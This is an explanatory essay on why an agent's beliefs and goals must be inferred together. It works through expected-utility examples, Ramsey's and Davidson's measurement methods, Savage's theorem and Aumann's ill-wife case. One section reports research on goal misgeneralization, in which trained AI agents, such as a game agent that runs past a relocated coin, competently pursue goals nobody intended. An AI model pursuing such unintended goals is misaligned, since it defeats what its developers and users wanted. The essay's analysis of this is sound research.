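# Wrong goal or false belief: how attributions of belief and desire depend on each other when an agent fails

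## How a belief and a goal together explain an action

A belief–desire explanation of an action cites what the agent takes to be true and what it wants. An agent here is anything that chooses between courses of action, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. In the standard philosophical example, someone flips a light switch because she wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called such a belief and desire together the "primary reason" for the action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. Both the belief and the desire are necessary. A person who wants light but thinks the switch is a doorbell will leave it alone, and so will a person who knows what the switch does but prefers the dark.

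The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports the standard view that beliefs and desires together completely determine what an agent does on a given occasion, and notes that some dispute it. On this view, someone who knew both could work out the action. Inferring the belief and desire from the action is harder, because different combinations of the two may lead to the same action. Frank Ramsey and Donald Davidson both held that an observer has to infer belief and desire together, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* quotes Davidson's remark that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one by one from her choices. This difficulty matters in practice when an agent fails at a task, because a wrong goal and a false belief can produce the same mistake.

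### Numbers for beliefs and wants

Decision theorists express both halves as numbers. A probability between 0 and 1 measures how likely the agent takes some state of the world to be. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of the probability of the outcome times its utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

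An agent that maximises expected utility picks the act with the largest sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the probability of rain at 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the probabilities stay the same but the three values become 4, 2 and 8, she still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and taking it 4, so she leaves it. Her choice therefore depends on the distances between utilities as well as their order. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every utility, or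 multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

A change of belief would have had the same effect. With the original values of 5, 0 and 10, a walker who thought the probability of rain was 0.4 would value leaving the umbrella at 6, so she would leave it too. A neighbour who sees her set off without it cannot tell whether she minds rain less or thinks it less likely.

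### The red-box robot

Suppose an operator sends a robot to a storeroom for a red box. The room has a left shelf and a right shelf. One holds a red box and the other a blue one. The robot has time to visit only one shelf and brings back whatever box it finds there. It goes to the right shelf and returns with the blue box.

On Account A, the robot has the right goal and a false belief. It values the red box at 10 and the blue box at 0, but it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the red box being on the right, when the red box is on the left. For the robot, the expected value of going right is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and that of going left is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2.

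On Account B the robot has a true belief and the wrong goal. It knows the red box is on the left and the blue box is on the right, and it values red at 2 and blue at 8. Going right is again worth 8 and going left 2.

On both accounts, the robot chooses the right shelf and values going there 6 more than going to the left. Suppose it sometimes chose the worse option, and did so more often the closer the two options were in value. It would then make this mistake equally often on both accounts, so watching it repeat the errand a thousand times under the same conditions would not show which account is correct.

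A little algebra shows how far the trouble extends. Write p for the probability the robot gives to red being on the right, r for the value it puts on red and b for the value it puts on blue. Going right is worth pr + (1 − p)b, going left is worth (1 − p)r + pb, and the gap between them is

(2p − 1) × (r − b).

One factor holds only belief and the other only value, and the robot's behaviour reveals their product. Accounts A and B are two members of a large family, all of which make the right shelf worth exactly 8 and the left shelf exactly 2:

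| Probability that red is on the right | Value of red | Value of blue | Choice once the robot learns that red is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Account B) | 2 | 8 | right |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 8.75 | right |
| 0.8 (Account A) | 10 | 0 | left |
| 0.9 | 8.75 | 1.25 | left |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | left |

In general, a choice constrains an agent's probabilities and values only through sums of probability times value.

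People are in the same position as the robot. Thomas Kwa's forum post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two hypothetical billionaire donors, April and Autumn, who at first give to a malaria charity. Both think that research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a 0.001% chance of working and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is 100,000 lives, less than the malaria charity offers. April then raises her estimate of the odds to 10%. Autumn keeps her estimate at 0.001% but is persuaded by moral arguments to give great weight to the far future, and now values success at 100 trillion lives. The expected value is now 1 billion lives for both of them, so they move their money to alignment research. They make the same donation even though April changed a belief about the facts and Autumn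 changed her values.

New information does separate such pairs, because evidence changes probabilities but not values. The discussion beneath the post gives the example of a founder whose startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but who finds it more comfortable to think of this as a 90% chance of making $1 billion. The expected profit is $900 million either way. The founder then receives news that is twice as likely to arrive if the startup will succeed as if it will fail. The 10% rises to about 18%, which raises the expected profit to about $1.64 billion. The 90% rises only to about 95%, for an expected profit of about $950 million, and would have to reach an impossible 164% to match.

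The last column of the table shows the same test applied to the robot. If the robot is shown where the red box is and registers what it sees, then under Account A it now values the left shelf at 10 and the right at 0, and turns left. Under Account B it learns nothing new and goes right again.

### The same parts in a trained system

Researchers who build artificial agents have their own vocabulary for all this. Many agents come out of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, lay out the usual model, in which an agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action a and lands in a new state s′. The reward function r(s, a) gives a number for each state and action, and is the counterpart of a utility function. The agent's policy is the rule that says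 what it does in each state, or with what probability it does each thing. In each state the best policy takes the action for which

r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

is largest. Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, V(s′) is the discounted total reward to expect from s′ onwards, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is once more one of probabilities times values. The policy is also all that an observer of behaviour can ever learn, however long the watch.

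The probabilities in that formula can describe either how the world works or how the agent takes it to work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) distinguish the two. They call the agent's version its world model, and define a belief as any probabilistic statement derived from that model, such as 80% confidence that a certain decision will cause a certain event. They deliberately limit the definition to describing the agent's decisions in a way that tracks its behaviour, and make no claim about its internal workings.

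Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a reward function from observed behaviour. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers care about in a route. The method has an identification problem because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For instance, adding a constant to every reward does not change what the agent does. Uncertainty about the agent's beliefs adds to this problem.

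### Failure in new conditions

An agent that does well throughout training may fail afterwards because of a distribution shift, a change between the conditions it trained in and those it now meets. Training can leave either the agent's beliefs or its goal undetermined. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments turn out among ordinary patients, and then meets patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models fit everything seen in training equally well. For the new patients, the expected utilities of the first and second treatments are 0.8 and 0.2 under one model, but 0.4 and 0.8 under the other. The goal is the same in both cases, so the agent's behaviour in the new setting depends on a belief that training never tested. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a similar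 problem can arise with goals. If two goals have the same best policies in every training environment, training may produce a capable agent whose world model is correct but whose goal is the unintended one.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the usual names for two ways an agent can fail after a shift in conditions. In capability misgeneralization, the agent acts incompetently in the new conditions. In goal misgeneralization, it acts competently but towards a goal that nobody intended. For example, in an experiment reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), a video-game agent ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, where the developers or users gave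 the system a poor stand-in for what they wanted. A misgeneralized goal can arise even when the training reward was correct.

It is less clear how these definitions classify a failure caused by a false belief. Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. On that reading, the robot in Account A has a capability failure. But their formal definition tests whether the agent earns little reward while its path is more probable for a reward-seeking agent than for a fixed policy with no aim. The test includes a term for the reward the agent may be seeking but none for what it may believe. A robot that drives straight to a shelf and collects a blue box would therefore probably count as pursuing blue boxes, whether Account A or Account B is true. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,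 also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new conditions, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform well. Both robots could meet this definition, which Shah, Varma and colleagues say does not require any inner "desire". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concedes that failures of capability and of goal are distinct in the abstract but often hard to tell apart, partly because a wrong goal may itself lead to a capability failure.

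Choosing between the two accounts matters because they call for different repairs, and the wrong repair can do harm. Account A calls for a better map or camera, and Account B for a change in what the robot values. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of what its actions lead to and scores each plan with a learned model of reward. Better predictions would usually make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is biased, they would make it more competent at the wrong thing. For example, if the red-box robot has the values of Account B, 2 for red and 8 for blue, and the false belief of Account A, it values the left shelf at 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 and the right shelf at 3.2. It goes left to look for the blue box and comes back with the red one, which the operator sees as a success. If an engineer then corrects the map, the robot will reliably fetch the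 blue box.

People mostly resolve the ambiguity by already knowing either the goal or the belief. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that an animal's basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, are rarely in doubt, so its actions are a fair guide to its beliefs. But with a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain.

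When an agent fails outside its training conditions, what can each kind of evidence show about whether its goal or its belief was at fault? The evidence includes philosophical arguments, theorems about coherent and irrational agents, and experiments on people, simulated planners, game-playing agents and language models.

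## Ramsey's and Davidson's argument that belief and desire are inferred together

The argument that an observer has to infer belief and desire together goes back to *Truth and Probability*, an essay that the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He measured a belief by how far the person would act on it, rather than by how strongly they felt it, because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Since a person's actions also depend on what they want, he had to take desire into account as well.

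One of his examples is a walker at a crossroads who thinks, without being certain, that one of two roads is the right one. The walker sets off along it and then sees someone across the fields who would know. How long a detour is the answer worth? Write p for the walker's degree of belief that the road is right, r for the value of reaching the right place and w for the value of reaching the wrong one. Walking on is worth pr + (1 − p)w, and asking is worth r minus the cost of the detour. The longest detour the walker would make is therefore the one that costs

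(1 − p) × (r − w).

Suppose the walker would accept an inconvenience of at most 2 units to cross the fields and ask the way. If reaching the right place is worth 10 units more than reaching the wrong one, the walker believes to degree 0.8 that the road is right. If it is worth only 4 units more, the degree of belief is 0.5. So a fairly confident walker who badly wants to arrive and an undecided one who cares much less will cross the same fields to ask.

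The established way to measure a belief was to offer someone a bet and find the worst odds they would accept. Ramsey thought this sound in principle but inexact. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has many, and some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake, so the odds a person accepts depend on their wants as well as their beliefs.

### Ramsey's way out

Ramsey's solution starts from what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth or falsity does not in itself affect how much the person values anything. For most people, "this coin will land heads" comes close.

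Suppose Clara prefers a bicycle to a pen. She can have the bicycle if the coin lands heads and the pen if it lands tails, or the pen on heads and the bicycle on tails. If p is her degree of belief in heads, the first offer is worth more to her than the second by

(2p − 1) × (value of bicycle − value of pen).

This has the same form as the product that hid the red-box robot's error. But if Clara is indifferent between the offers, the product is zero. The second factor cannot be zero, because she prefers the bicycle. The first factor must therefore be zero, which means that p is one half. Ramsey has thus found Clara's degree of belief without knowing how much she values either prize.

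He can now use the coin to measure her values. He sets the pen at 0 and the bicycle at 10. If Clara is indifferent between a lamp for certain and a toss of the coin for the bicycle or the pen, the lamp is worth 5. If she is indifferent between a radio for certain and a toss for the bicycle or the lamp, the radio is worth 7.5. A more general rule covers prizes outside this range. If she is indifferent between "A on heads, D on tails" and "B on heads, C on tails", then A exceeds B in value by as much as C exceeds D. The result is an interval scale, which means that only its zero and unit are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* compares it to temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

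With the values in hand, Ramsey can measure any other belief. Suppose Clara is indifferent between the radio for certain and an offer of the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the pen if it does not. The offer is worth 10 times her degree of belief in rain, and the radio is worth 7.5, so she believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain. In general,

degree of belief = (sure prize − losing prize) ÷ (winning prize − losing prize),

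with each prize standing for its value. Other prizes have to give the same answer. An offer of the bicycle if it rains and the lamp if it does not should be worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 5 = 8.75 to her. If she would swap it for the radio, no single degree of belief in rain fits her choices.

Ramsey both stated the problem and solved it, on certain assumptions. He assumed that people choose the option with the highest expected value, though he knew this was only roughly true. His definition of a degree of belief also presupposes that a person's degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation add up to 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The person must also trust the offers. Ramsey imagined an observer with the power of the Almighty, who could promise any course of events and convince the person that the promise would be kept.

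Neutrality is the assumption that has drawn the most doubt. Suppose a football fan values champagne at 10 if her team wins and 4 if it loses, and beer at 2 either way. She is indifferent between an offer of champagne for a win and beer for a loss, and the reverse offer. An observer who assumed that the result of the match was neutral would conclude that she gives her team an even chance of winning. Her actual probability is 0.2, which makes both offers worth 3.6 to her.

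### The experiment with nonsense dice

In 1954 Davidson, his fellow Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes, and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried Ramsey's idea on real people. They published the results in a technical report, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955), and then in a book, *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* (1957).

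Davidson and colleagues were trying to improve on an experiment at Harvard by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who had measured how much people value small sums of money by assuming that their subjects' beliefs matched the true odds. Davidson's group objected that the data supported this procedure no more than the opposite one, which assumes how much people value money and infers their beliefs. Suppose someone is just willing to take a bet with an even chance of winning 10 cents or losing 5. If she believes the odds are even, a gain of 10 cents pleases her only as much as a loss of 5 hurts. If she values every cent equally, she must think her chance of winning is only one third.

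The experimenters first needed an event that their subjects believed to degree one half. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* reports that a coin did not work, because subjects in pilot sessions often preferred to bet on heads. After trying several other games, the team had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, hoping that subjects would have no feelings about either. Two similar dice carried other syllables.

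The subjects were nineteen male students who had signed up to staple for a dollar an hour and agreed to gamble with their wages instead. All nineteen treated the two syllables on a die as equally likely, to within a cent. The experimenters then assigned a value of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, and looked for the sums that subjects valued at −5, −3, 3 and 5. To find the sum at −3, they offered each subject a choice between losing 4 cents for certain and a throw of the die that would either win 6 cents or lose some larger amount. One student switched options when that amount was between 10 and 11 cents. Someone who valued money in exact proportion to its amount would have switched at 14 cents.

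Each new sum led to predictions about further choices, and the predictions held for fifteen of the nineteen students. Only twenty of the sixty ranges of money found for those fifteen contained the sum that someone who valued every cent equally would have given. So it would have been a mistake to assume the students' values and infer their beliefs from their bets.

For the last step, the team used a die with two rounded ends, which could land on only four sides. They offered one prize if a named side came up and another if it did not. Suppose a subject compares two such bets, with prizes valued on the scale already found. The first gives +3 if the named side comes up and x otherwise, and the second gives −3 if the named side comes up and +1 otherwise. If he is indifferent between them when x is −1, he believes to degree 0.25 that the named side will come up. If he is indifferent only when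 x is −0.5, the degree is 0.2. Seven students took this test with three different sets of prizes. Five of them gave consistent answers across the three sets, and four of those five put the chance below the true figure of one quarter. The average was about 0.21.

With five people, that average means little, and the experimenters said they included the probability results mainly to illustrate the method. But the experiment showed that an observer can sometimes separate belief from value using choices alone, though doing so takes much care. Wins and losses made the subjects hopeful or gloomy and changed their choices, so the experimenters put off most of the payments until the end. After a syllable came up three times in a row, most subjects thought it less likely to come up again, so the experimenters had to rotate the dice.

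Of the four students who failed the test of values, two had not wanted to gamble, and the other two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically. Davidson and colleagues warn that when a prediction fails, the mistake need not lie in the choice that contradicted it. The whole pattern of choices is inconsistent, and the early ones are no better evidence than the late ones of what the student really valued.

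### Rationality and the third unknown

A later experiment was less successful. Moscati reports that in 1955 Davidson and Suppes asked seven music students to choose between gambles for classical records, and that many of the choices were cyclical. If someone prefers record A to B, B to C and C to A, no numbers can represent how much they value each record, since A would have to be worth more than itself. Moscati attributes the cycles to most of the students finding the records too similar.

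An observer might say that such a student changed her mind halfway through, mistook one record for another, or has no settled preferences to measure. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson drew a general conclusion from such difficulties. Beliefs and desires explain an action by making it reasonable in the agent's eyes, so an observer can assign them only by finding a coherent pattern. In *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976), he discussed the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that an explanation by reasons needs the agent's rationality as an additional empirical premise. Hempel had recognized that any test for an agent's goals assumes some of her beliefs, and vice versa. Davidson replied that an agent must be largely rational to count as having beliefs and desires at all, so rationality is not a further trait to check for once they are found. Suppes did not fully agree. In *Davidson's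 Views on Psychology as a Science*, he recalls their joint experiments and says that their views of psychology, and of science in general, diverge.

Another gap in Ramsey's procedure is that it assumes the agent understands the offers. The Stanford experimenters described theirs in words, so a subject who misunderstood would have been choosing between different options from the ones on the score sheet. This may have happened to one of the eight students they measured twice. Across the eight, the second results failed to overlap the first in six places, and four of those six belonged to a foreign student who had some difficulty with the language. Either the value he placed on money or his understanding of the offers may have changed between the sessions.

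The meaning of the agent's words is therefore a third unknown. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), Davidson compared it with Ramsey's problem. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means in her language and partly because of what she believes, so an observer who knows only that she holds it true must infer both from that one fact. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, published the same year, uses the example of ketches and yawls, sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast. A ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. He may have misjudged where the mast stands, or he may use "yawl" for the boats you call ketches.

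Davidson held one of the unknowns fixed, much as Ramsey had used an event with a known degree of belief to measure values. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and uses that assumption to work out what the speaker's sentences mean. If a stranger utters a sentence whenever it rains and at no other time, the sentence probably means that it is raining. It could mean that the sky is clear, but only if the stranger is wrong every time.

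Davidson later tried to infer belief, desire and meaning together. In *Toward a unified theory of meaning and action* (1980), he argues that the three depend on one another, so analysing one or two of them in terms of the rest is fruitless. He outlines a single method for interpreting an agent's speech and measuring both her degrees of belief and how desirable she finds things.

The evidence in this method is which of two sentences the agent would rather have true, and the observer need not know at the start what either sentence means. Davidson borrowed the machinery from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who treated the desirability of a proposition as the value of the news that it is true, with zero for news of something that could not have been otherwise. Suppose that for a farmer the news that it will rain has a desirability of 3, and the news that it will stay dry has one of −1.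 If p is her degree of belief in rain, then

p × 3 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 0,

and p is 0.25. News of a dry day hardly disappoints her because she expected one. To apply the formula, the observer must know which of her sentences is the negation of which, and Davidson showed how the pattern of preferences could identify a logical connective meaning "not both", from which one can build "not", "and" and "or". Only then does the observer turn to the meanings of her other words, with her degrees of belief and desirabilities already in place.

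### One choice and all possible choices

Arithmetic like the robot's or the walker's shows that any one choice fits many pairs of belief and desire. The claim that many pairs would still fit all the choices an agent would make, under every possible offer, is much stronger, and Ramsey's procedure counts against it. If an agent meets Ramsey's conditions, its choices among a series of well-chosen offers will determine its degrees of belief, and its values up to the choice of a zero and a unit.

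Davidson did not need the stronger claim either, since if it were true, no method could yield separate measures of belief and desirability. He accepted that some indeterminacy remains in what an agent means and believes, and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, in which two sets of numbers record the same facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* states more starkly that there can never be one uniquely correct way of determining an agent's meanings and beliefs. Uniqueness theorems address whether any indeterminacy between belief and desire remains when a perfectly coherent agent has made every possible choice, but philosophers dispute what those theorems prove.

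The weak claim matters most when an agent has just failed, because the failure is only one choice. An observer who can offer the agent other choices can learn more. If the operator offered the red-box robot both boxes, its choice would show which one it values more, provided that it could tell red from blue. But Ramsey's full procedure requires an agent that will consider dozens of artificial offers, understand and believe them, and keep the same beliefs and desires throughout. Even among paid students who had accepted an invitation to gamble, four out of nineteen did not meet these requirements.

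### Lewis's version and the objection to charity

In *Radical Interpretation*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body and what would have happened in other circumstances. At the outset, we know nothing of his beliefs, his desires or the meanings of his words. Lewis imagines observers with this knowledge only to dramatise his question, which is how, and how far, the physical facts determine the rest.

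Lewis lists six principles that a correct account of Karl must mostly satisfy. Two link Karl's beliefs and desires to the physical facts. The Rationalization Principle requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does, so that if his arm goes up, raising it has the highest expected utility for him. Many accounts would pass that test, including some in which Karl wants absurd things and believes that raising his arm will bring them about. Lewis's version of the Principle of Charity rules out many of these accounts. The other four principles concern language and require, for example, that Karl's words follow rules that can be stated in a finite space, and that his beliefs be the same whether expressed in his language or in ours.

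Lewis's version of charity allows for excusable error. He quotes Davidson's aim of finding a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but thinks it more charitable to consider what Karl has had a chance to learn. We should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. Lewis's improved principle requires that a common method of learning would lead from our evidence to our beliefs and from Karl's evidence to his, and that a common set of basic values would yield our desires given our beliefs and Karl's desires given his. In a 1983 postscript (Lewis, *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*), he added that he had framed the problem too individualistically, because Karl belongs to a kind and facts about its other members matter too.

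One could object that both versions of charity describe a policy of the interpreter and tell us nothing about the agent. If I assume that you mostly agree with me, I discover nothing by concluding that you do. Lewis replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" Davidson has a deeper reply, which Marcia Cavell sets out in the introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004) as it applies to comparing the values of different people. An interpreter has to use her own standards, but that would make the result subjective only if we had some other idea of what beliefs and desires are really like. Davidson thinks we have none, so the best interpretation anyone can devise is as objective as the subject allows.

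Davidson's reply will not be accepted by someone who thinks that beliefs and goals are states inside the agent that a good enough examination of its workings could find. Even if Davidson is right, his reply defends charity only towards an agent's outlook as a whole. It rules out an agent that is wrong about nearly everything, but any particular belief may still be false.

Under Davidson's formula for charity, we assume both that an agent believes what is true and that it wants what it ought to want. When the agent fails through a bad choice, at least one of these assumptions must be false. If we keep the assumption about belief, we must attribute the mistake to a wrong goal, and if we keep the one about desire, we must attribute it to a false belief.

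Lewis's appeal to evidence gives some help here. Suppose Karl walks to a shop and finds it shut. If it was open yesterday and nobody had told him it would close, we would have made the same mistake, so the charitable reading is that he wanted to buy something and had a false belief. If he had read a notice of the closure on the door the night before, it is more likely that he was out for the walk, though he may be bad at learning from notices. Lewis allows for that possibility. He says that a person's upbringing may affect his way of learning and his basic values, and that we cannot tell exactly how from common sense. He advises leaving such effects out of the principle and then not applying it too strictly.

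## What a perfectly coherent agent's choices leave undecided

Suppose an observer could put every conceivable choice to an agent that never contradicts itself. The agent has none of the Stanford students' weaknesses, and it will rank any offer, however strange. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem that seems to show that the agent's choices would completely reveal its beliefs and values.

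### Savage's theorem

Savage starts from a set of states, which are the ways the world might turn out, and a set of consequences, such as sums of money. Any assignment of consequences to states is an act, such as "win $10 if it rains and nothing otherwise", and the agent has to rank all possible acts. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys his postulates, there is a utility function and exactly one probability function for which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Only the zero and the unit of the utility function are arbitrary.

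Savage's third postulate requires that an agent who prefers $10 to $5 also prefers it supposing that it rains, or supposing any other event that makes a difference to its choices. His fourth requires that an agent who would rather win $10 if it rains than if it snows would also rather win $1,000 if it rains than if it snows. An observer can then use bets to find which events the agent considers more likely, without Ramsey's neutral proposition. If the agent prefers a bet on rain to a bet on any 59 of a hundred equally likely lottery tickets, but prefers a bet on any 61 tickets to a bet on rain, its probability for rain is about 0.6.

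This method assumes that the agent values the prize equally whether or not it rains. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, points out that Savage's postulates do not imply this assumption. It is a convention that no choice could refute, and without it, infinitely many probability functions fit the same choices.

### Trading probability against value

Write p(s) for the probability of state s and u(x, s) for the value of consequence x in that state. An act that yields f(s) in state s has the expected utility

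Σ p(s) × u(f(s), s).

Now choose a positive factor γ(s) for each state, so that the products p(s)γ(s) still add up to 1. Multiply each state's probability by its factor and divide all the utilities in that state by the same factor:

Σ [p(s)γ(s)] × [u(f(s), s) ÷ γ(s)] = Σ p(s) × u(f(s), s).

The factors cancel, so every act keeps its expected utility. For example, suppose an agent gives rain and dry weather a probability of 0.5 each. With factors of 1.6 and 0.4, the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2, the utilities in rain shrink to 0.625 of what they were, and those in dry weather grow by a factor of 2.5. Two acts worked through on both accounts give these figures:

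| | First account | Second account |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain, of dry weather | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Utility of act A in rain, in dry weather | 10, 2 | 6.25, 5 |
| Utility of act B in rain, in dry weather | 4, 9 | 2.5, 22.5 |
| Expected utility of A | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of B | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Evidence does not settle which description is right either. It seemed to separate the two descriptions of the startup founder, a 10% chance of $9 billion and a 90% chance of $1 billion, but only if a dollar is worth the same to the founder whether the startup succeeds or fails. Suppose a buyer offers $1.2 billion for the company. Going from the first description to the second multiplies the chance of success by 9 and divides the chance of failure by 9, so the buyer's money has to be worth a ninth as much if the startup succeeds and nine times as much if it fails. Before the news, the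 offer is worth 1.2 and the startup 0.9 on both descriptions, so the founder would sell. After the news, the founder keeps the company on both descriptions, because the startup is worth 1.64 and the offer 1.2 on the first, and the startup is worth 0.95 and the offer 0.69 on the second.

The red-box robot also has a further account, Account C. On Account A, the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the red box being on the right and values the box at 10 wherever it is. On Account C, it puts that probability at only 0.2, but values a red box at 40 if it comes from the right shelf and at 2.5 if it comes from the left. On both accounts, the right shelf has an expected value of 8 and the left shelf 2. The robot on Account C correctly thinks the red box is more likely to be on the left, and makes its mistake because of an odd goal.

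Neither bets on where the boxes are nor news about them would distinguish Account A from Account C. On either account, the robot will fetch the red box if the operator shows it where the box is, so the operator can make that repair without knowing which account is right. Most people would dismiss Account C as absurd, and they may well be right, but they would be relying on an assumption about what robots value that did not come from the robot's choices.

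In other cases it is much less obvious what has the same value in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, describe an agent who bets for prizes in two currencies, where each state has a different exchange rate. In a simple version, a dollar buys 100 yen in one state and 400 in the other. The agent values small sums in proportion to their size, and is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning one in the second. An observer who assumes a dollar has the same value in both states infers that each state has a probability of 0.5. But 100 yen is worth a dollar in the first state and only 25 cents in the second, so the agent will pay four times as much for a bet that wins 100 yen in the first state as for one that wins 100 yen in the second. An observer who assumes a yen has the same value in both states therefore infers probabilities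 of 0.8 and 0.2. Each observer can cite Savage's theorem and call the result the agent's unique probabilities.

### The man whose wife is ill

The most famous example comes from Robert Aumann's letter to Leonard Savage of 8 January 1971 (Aumann, 1987). A man's wife is gravely ill and faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) calls the man Mr Smith and makes him a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has a reason to want his opinion of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to infer it from his bets.

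Mr Smith thinks his wife's operation is equally likely to succeed or fail. If she dies, he will be downhearted and enjoy money half as much. A bet that pays $100 if she lives is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and one that pays $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. Because the first bet is worth twice as much to him, the decision theorist reports that he gives her two chances in three of surviving. His choices obey all of Savage's postulates, so they don't reveal the error, and his wife may agree to the operation because of a figure he does not believe. He surely also cares about her life far more than about any prize, but this does not show in his choices either. No bet affects whether she lives, so his concern for her adds the same amount to the value of every bet.

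Baccelli works through three other reactions. In one, his wife's death would make Mr Smith cautious, so he would value a sum of money at its square root rather than at face value. Suppose he can bet on her death, which he thinks has a probability of 0.5, or on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. With a prize of $100, the two bets are worth 5 and 10 to him, so he seems to think the second event more likely. With a prize of $9, they are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he seems to think the first more likely. This reversal breaks the fourth postulate, so the observer at least has a warning. If her death instead made him ascetic, so that he wanted less money, he would rather bet on something impossible than on her death.

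The last husband would be so devastated by his wife's death that no prize could matter to him. He would pay nothing for a bet on her death, just as if he were certain that she would live. His choices obey the postulates, and Savage's method gives her death a probability of zero. Baccelli concludes that the postulates support only one firm inference about probabilities, which is that an agent gives a probability above zero to any event that makes a difference to the agent's choices.

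Savage replied, according to Baccelli, that Aumann had described the consequences in too little detail. Mr Smith either wins $50 and his wife is alive, or wins $50 and she is dead, and he may value these two consequences as differently as he likes. The value of each fully described consequence then no longer depends on the state.

But Savage's agent must rank every assignment of consequences to states, including one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and his wife is alive" even in the states where she dies. Nobody could offer him such an act, and it is hard to see what preferring it would mean. Baccelli adds that economists of insurance regularly assume that money can be worth more or less to people when they are ill, and that the reply rules this out by definition.

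### Jeffrey's theory

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson borrowed, does not separate states from consequences. The agent ranks propositions, and "I win $50 and my wife is dead" is a proposition like any other. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that a coherent ranking of this kind fits a probability P and a desirability D. But the ranking fits other pairs as well, which the following formulas produce from the first:

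P′(X) = P(X) × (cD(X) + d)

D′(X) = (aD(X) + b) ÷ (cD(X) + d)

Here a, b, c and d are constants with ad − bc above zero, and cD(X) + d has to be positive for every proposition the agent considers possible. If a necessary truth has probability 1 and desirability 0 on both accounts, then d is 1 and b is 0. The constant a only changes the unit of desirability, so it can be set at 1. That leaves

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + cD(X)) and D′(X) = D(X) ÷ (1 + cD(X)).

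The product of probability and desirability stays the same, as it did with Savage's states. The new probabilities add up properly because both P and P × D do. The ranking also stays the same, because D ÷ (1 + cD) rises whenever D does.

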